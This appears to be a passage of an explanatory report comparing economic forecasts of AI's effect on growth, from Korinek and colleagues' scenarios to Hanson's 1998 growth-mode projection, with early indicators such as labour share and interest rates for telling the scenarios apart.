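This AI is far more capable than the one in the extreme scenario, which leaves all physical work to people, yet the growth rate is less than a quarter as high. The economists gave slow adoption, an ageing population, political responses and shortages of infrastructure as reasons. Korinek and colleagues assume in their extreme scenario that by 2030 firms use AI for 60 per cent of the work it can affect. Slow adoption could easily explain low growth in 2030, but it explains low growth in 2050 less well, so the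 economists must also expect something else to hold output back.

Short-term forecasts are similarly moderate. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists polled in late November expect growth to continue, and that their most common guess for the start of the next recession is 2029 or later. They think the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street banks' forecasts, puts US growth at 2.6 per cent in 2026 and 1.9 to 2.5 per cent in 2027.

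EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether US output per person will rise at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20 per cent that something like the extreme scenario will happen, but a few years late.

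### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast technological progress rather than GDP. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI systems' total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as people's, because developers use more computing power, find better algorithms and get more out of finished models.

Suppose people do 100 units of research and AI does 1. If people's research grows by 4 per cent a year and AI's grows 500 times as fast, AI does 21 units after one year. After two years, AI does 441 and people do 108. Total research effort hardly changes for years and then multiplies within months of AI catching up.

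How much faster technology would then advance depends on what research needs besides thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics and slower where experiments are expensive. In the earlier example of ten experiments in a row, instant thinking cut a project from 30 months to 20. To finish the project ten times faster, AI would have to need only one experiment or run all ten at once. That may be possible in some fields, but probably not in drug trials.

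| Forecast | Horizon | Number | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | Productivity +0.7% | Firms can profitably automate under 5% of tasks |
| Karger and colleagues, median | 2030 and 2050 | US growth of 2.5% a year | AI improves a lot but changes the economy slowly |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | US growth of 3.5% a year | Other limits hold back even very capable AI |
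| Korinek and colleagues | 2030 | US GDP +1.6%, +8.3% or +32% | AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of tasks |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Under ten years | A century of technological progress | More thinking is enough to speed up most research |

Jones and Tonetti's two simulations cover a similarly wide range, mainly because machines improve faster in one than in the other.

### Hanson's projection for 2025

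One forecast of this kind has now reached its date. In the paper that contains his model of machine intelligence, Hanson also reported a median projection that the world economy would shift around 2025 to doubling every one to two years, though he said it had "large uncertainties". The projection came from the history of growth, not from the model.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, starts from estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time they rely on population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He then looks for a small number of steady growth rates, or modes, that together reproduce the whole series. In the version he preferred when he revised the paper in May 2000, there are three:

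| Mode | Output doubles every | Becomes the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

He projects the next growth mode by assuming that it will resemble the earlier ones in how much faster growth becomes and how much the economy grows before the change. Each earlier shift made growth roughly 150 to 250 times faster. Another such shift would cut the doubling time to about two weeks.

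The timing is much less certain. A version with four modes gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode the present one resembles. A comment on *Phase transitions and AGI* likewise says that even if the sequence of modes is real, we have extremely little information about the time between them.

Hanson's own forecasts from June 1998 varied just as widely. In a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he wrote that the shift might come within about 50 years and bring a doubling time between one month and four years. His essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) put a shift to fast growth about a century and a half away.

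An economy that doubles every one to two years grows by 41 to 100 per cent a year. World output grew by a little over 3 per cent in 2025. In October 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent, which would double it in 19 years, according to a Bloomberg Economics estimate of the growth rate in 凤凰网's *AI助力全球经济跑赢趋势，风险向明年聚集* (2026).

The shift hasn't happened, but this is weak evidence against the method. Hanson's median date was 2025, so he gave the shift about an even chance of coming later. Someone who in 1998 gave equal odds to his projection and to the shift never happening should now give his projection about a one-in-three chance.

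If the method is right, ordinary growth today is also weak evidence about the 2030s. In an illustration Hanson gave in 2000, a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent (from 3.7 to 3.9 per cent, say). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. This example uses the two-week doubling time, and a slower mode would give more warning.

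A less famous miss in Hanson's forecast is more serious. In his preferred version, the industrial mode was still taking over from farming, so world growth should have kept rising even without a new mode. His figures imply growth of about 5 per cent a year in 2000 and nearly 6 per cent in 2026, well above the actual rate. The same version had already done badly in his own test, which used only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, while the four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. Hanson concluded that the method is worse at predicting timing than growth rates, but its growth rate for the industrial mode now looks doubtful too.

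None of this tests Hanson's model of machine intelligence, in which growth speeds up only after machine workers become cheaper than people. Korinek and colleagues' estimates for mid-2026 imply that AI does only about 1.4 per cent of the economy's tasks. Hanson had noted that 2025 was also roughly when cheap computers would match the power of the human brain. On the lowest estimate of that power they nearly have, since enough compute to match a brain rents for about $1.25 an hour, but cheap hardware has evidently not been enough by itself to automate most work.

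### Early signs of which scenario is right

Almost all of the divergence between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios comes after 2027, but some differences should be visible by the end of that year. Their approximate formulas give these values:

| End of 2027 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that firms do with AI | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| GDP growth during the year | 2.2% | 3.3% | About 6% |
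| Labour share | 59.7% | 58.7% | 56% |
| Yearly return on capital, after wear | 6.5% | 6.7% | 7.0% |

The banks' growth forecasts for 2027 fit the modest scenario best. But growth is an ambiguous sign, because building data centres raises GDP before the machines inside them do any work. A collapse in that spending could also cause a recession even if AI kept improving.

Changes in the **labour share** are harder to confuse with the effects of an investment boom. In the substantial scenario, it falls by four percentage points between 2026 and 2030, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. A fall of one point by the end of 2027 could be an ordinary fluctuation, so this measure would identify the extreme scenario early but take longer to distinguish the other two.

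Wages in exposed jobs can mislead if employers are slow to change them, so they have to be read together with employment. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust very slowly, cognitive workers earn 3 per cent more in 2030 than they would without AI, but 24 per cent of them are unemployed. If wages adjust at once, cognitive workers earn 42 per cent less than they would without AI, and unemployment stays low.

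The evidence so far is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a finding that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has lagged since late 2022, while wages there have not fallen. They also cite a 2025 study that found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Danish data show a similar decline, but it isn't strongly linked to which firms adopted AI.

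We can't use any of the three scenarios to test whether compute or energy is becoming the limiting input. For that we need to know the share of income that goes to the owners of compute and energy, not how much firms invest. Econbrowser reports that the largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more on investment than in 2026, but this reflects what they expect to earn rather than what they have earned. The share of income going to the owners of compute should keep rising after new data centres open if compute is becoming the limiting input, but will level off, as it did with earlier computers, if compute is only briefly scarce.

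**Interest rates** could move first, because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In the standard formula,

interest rate = impatience + η × expected growth of consumption

where η is the preference for even consumption, as in Korinek and Suh's model. If η is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 5.4 per cent would add 3.4 percentage points to interest rates after inflation. Korinek and colleagues leave this link out and acknowledge that it could raise the return on capital substantially.

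Short-term interest rates are a poor guide now, because most economists expect the Federal Reserve to raise them two or three times in the next four months to control inflation. Inflation-adjusted long-term rates are more useful, although they reflect only what investors believe. If those rates stayed flat while the labour share fell quickly, investors would probably be expecting machines to replace people without making the economy much richer.
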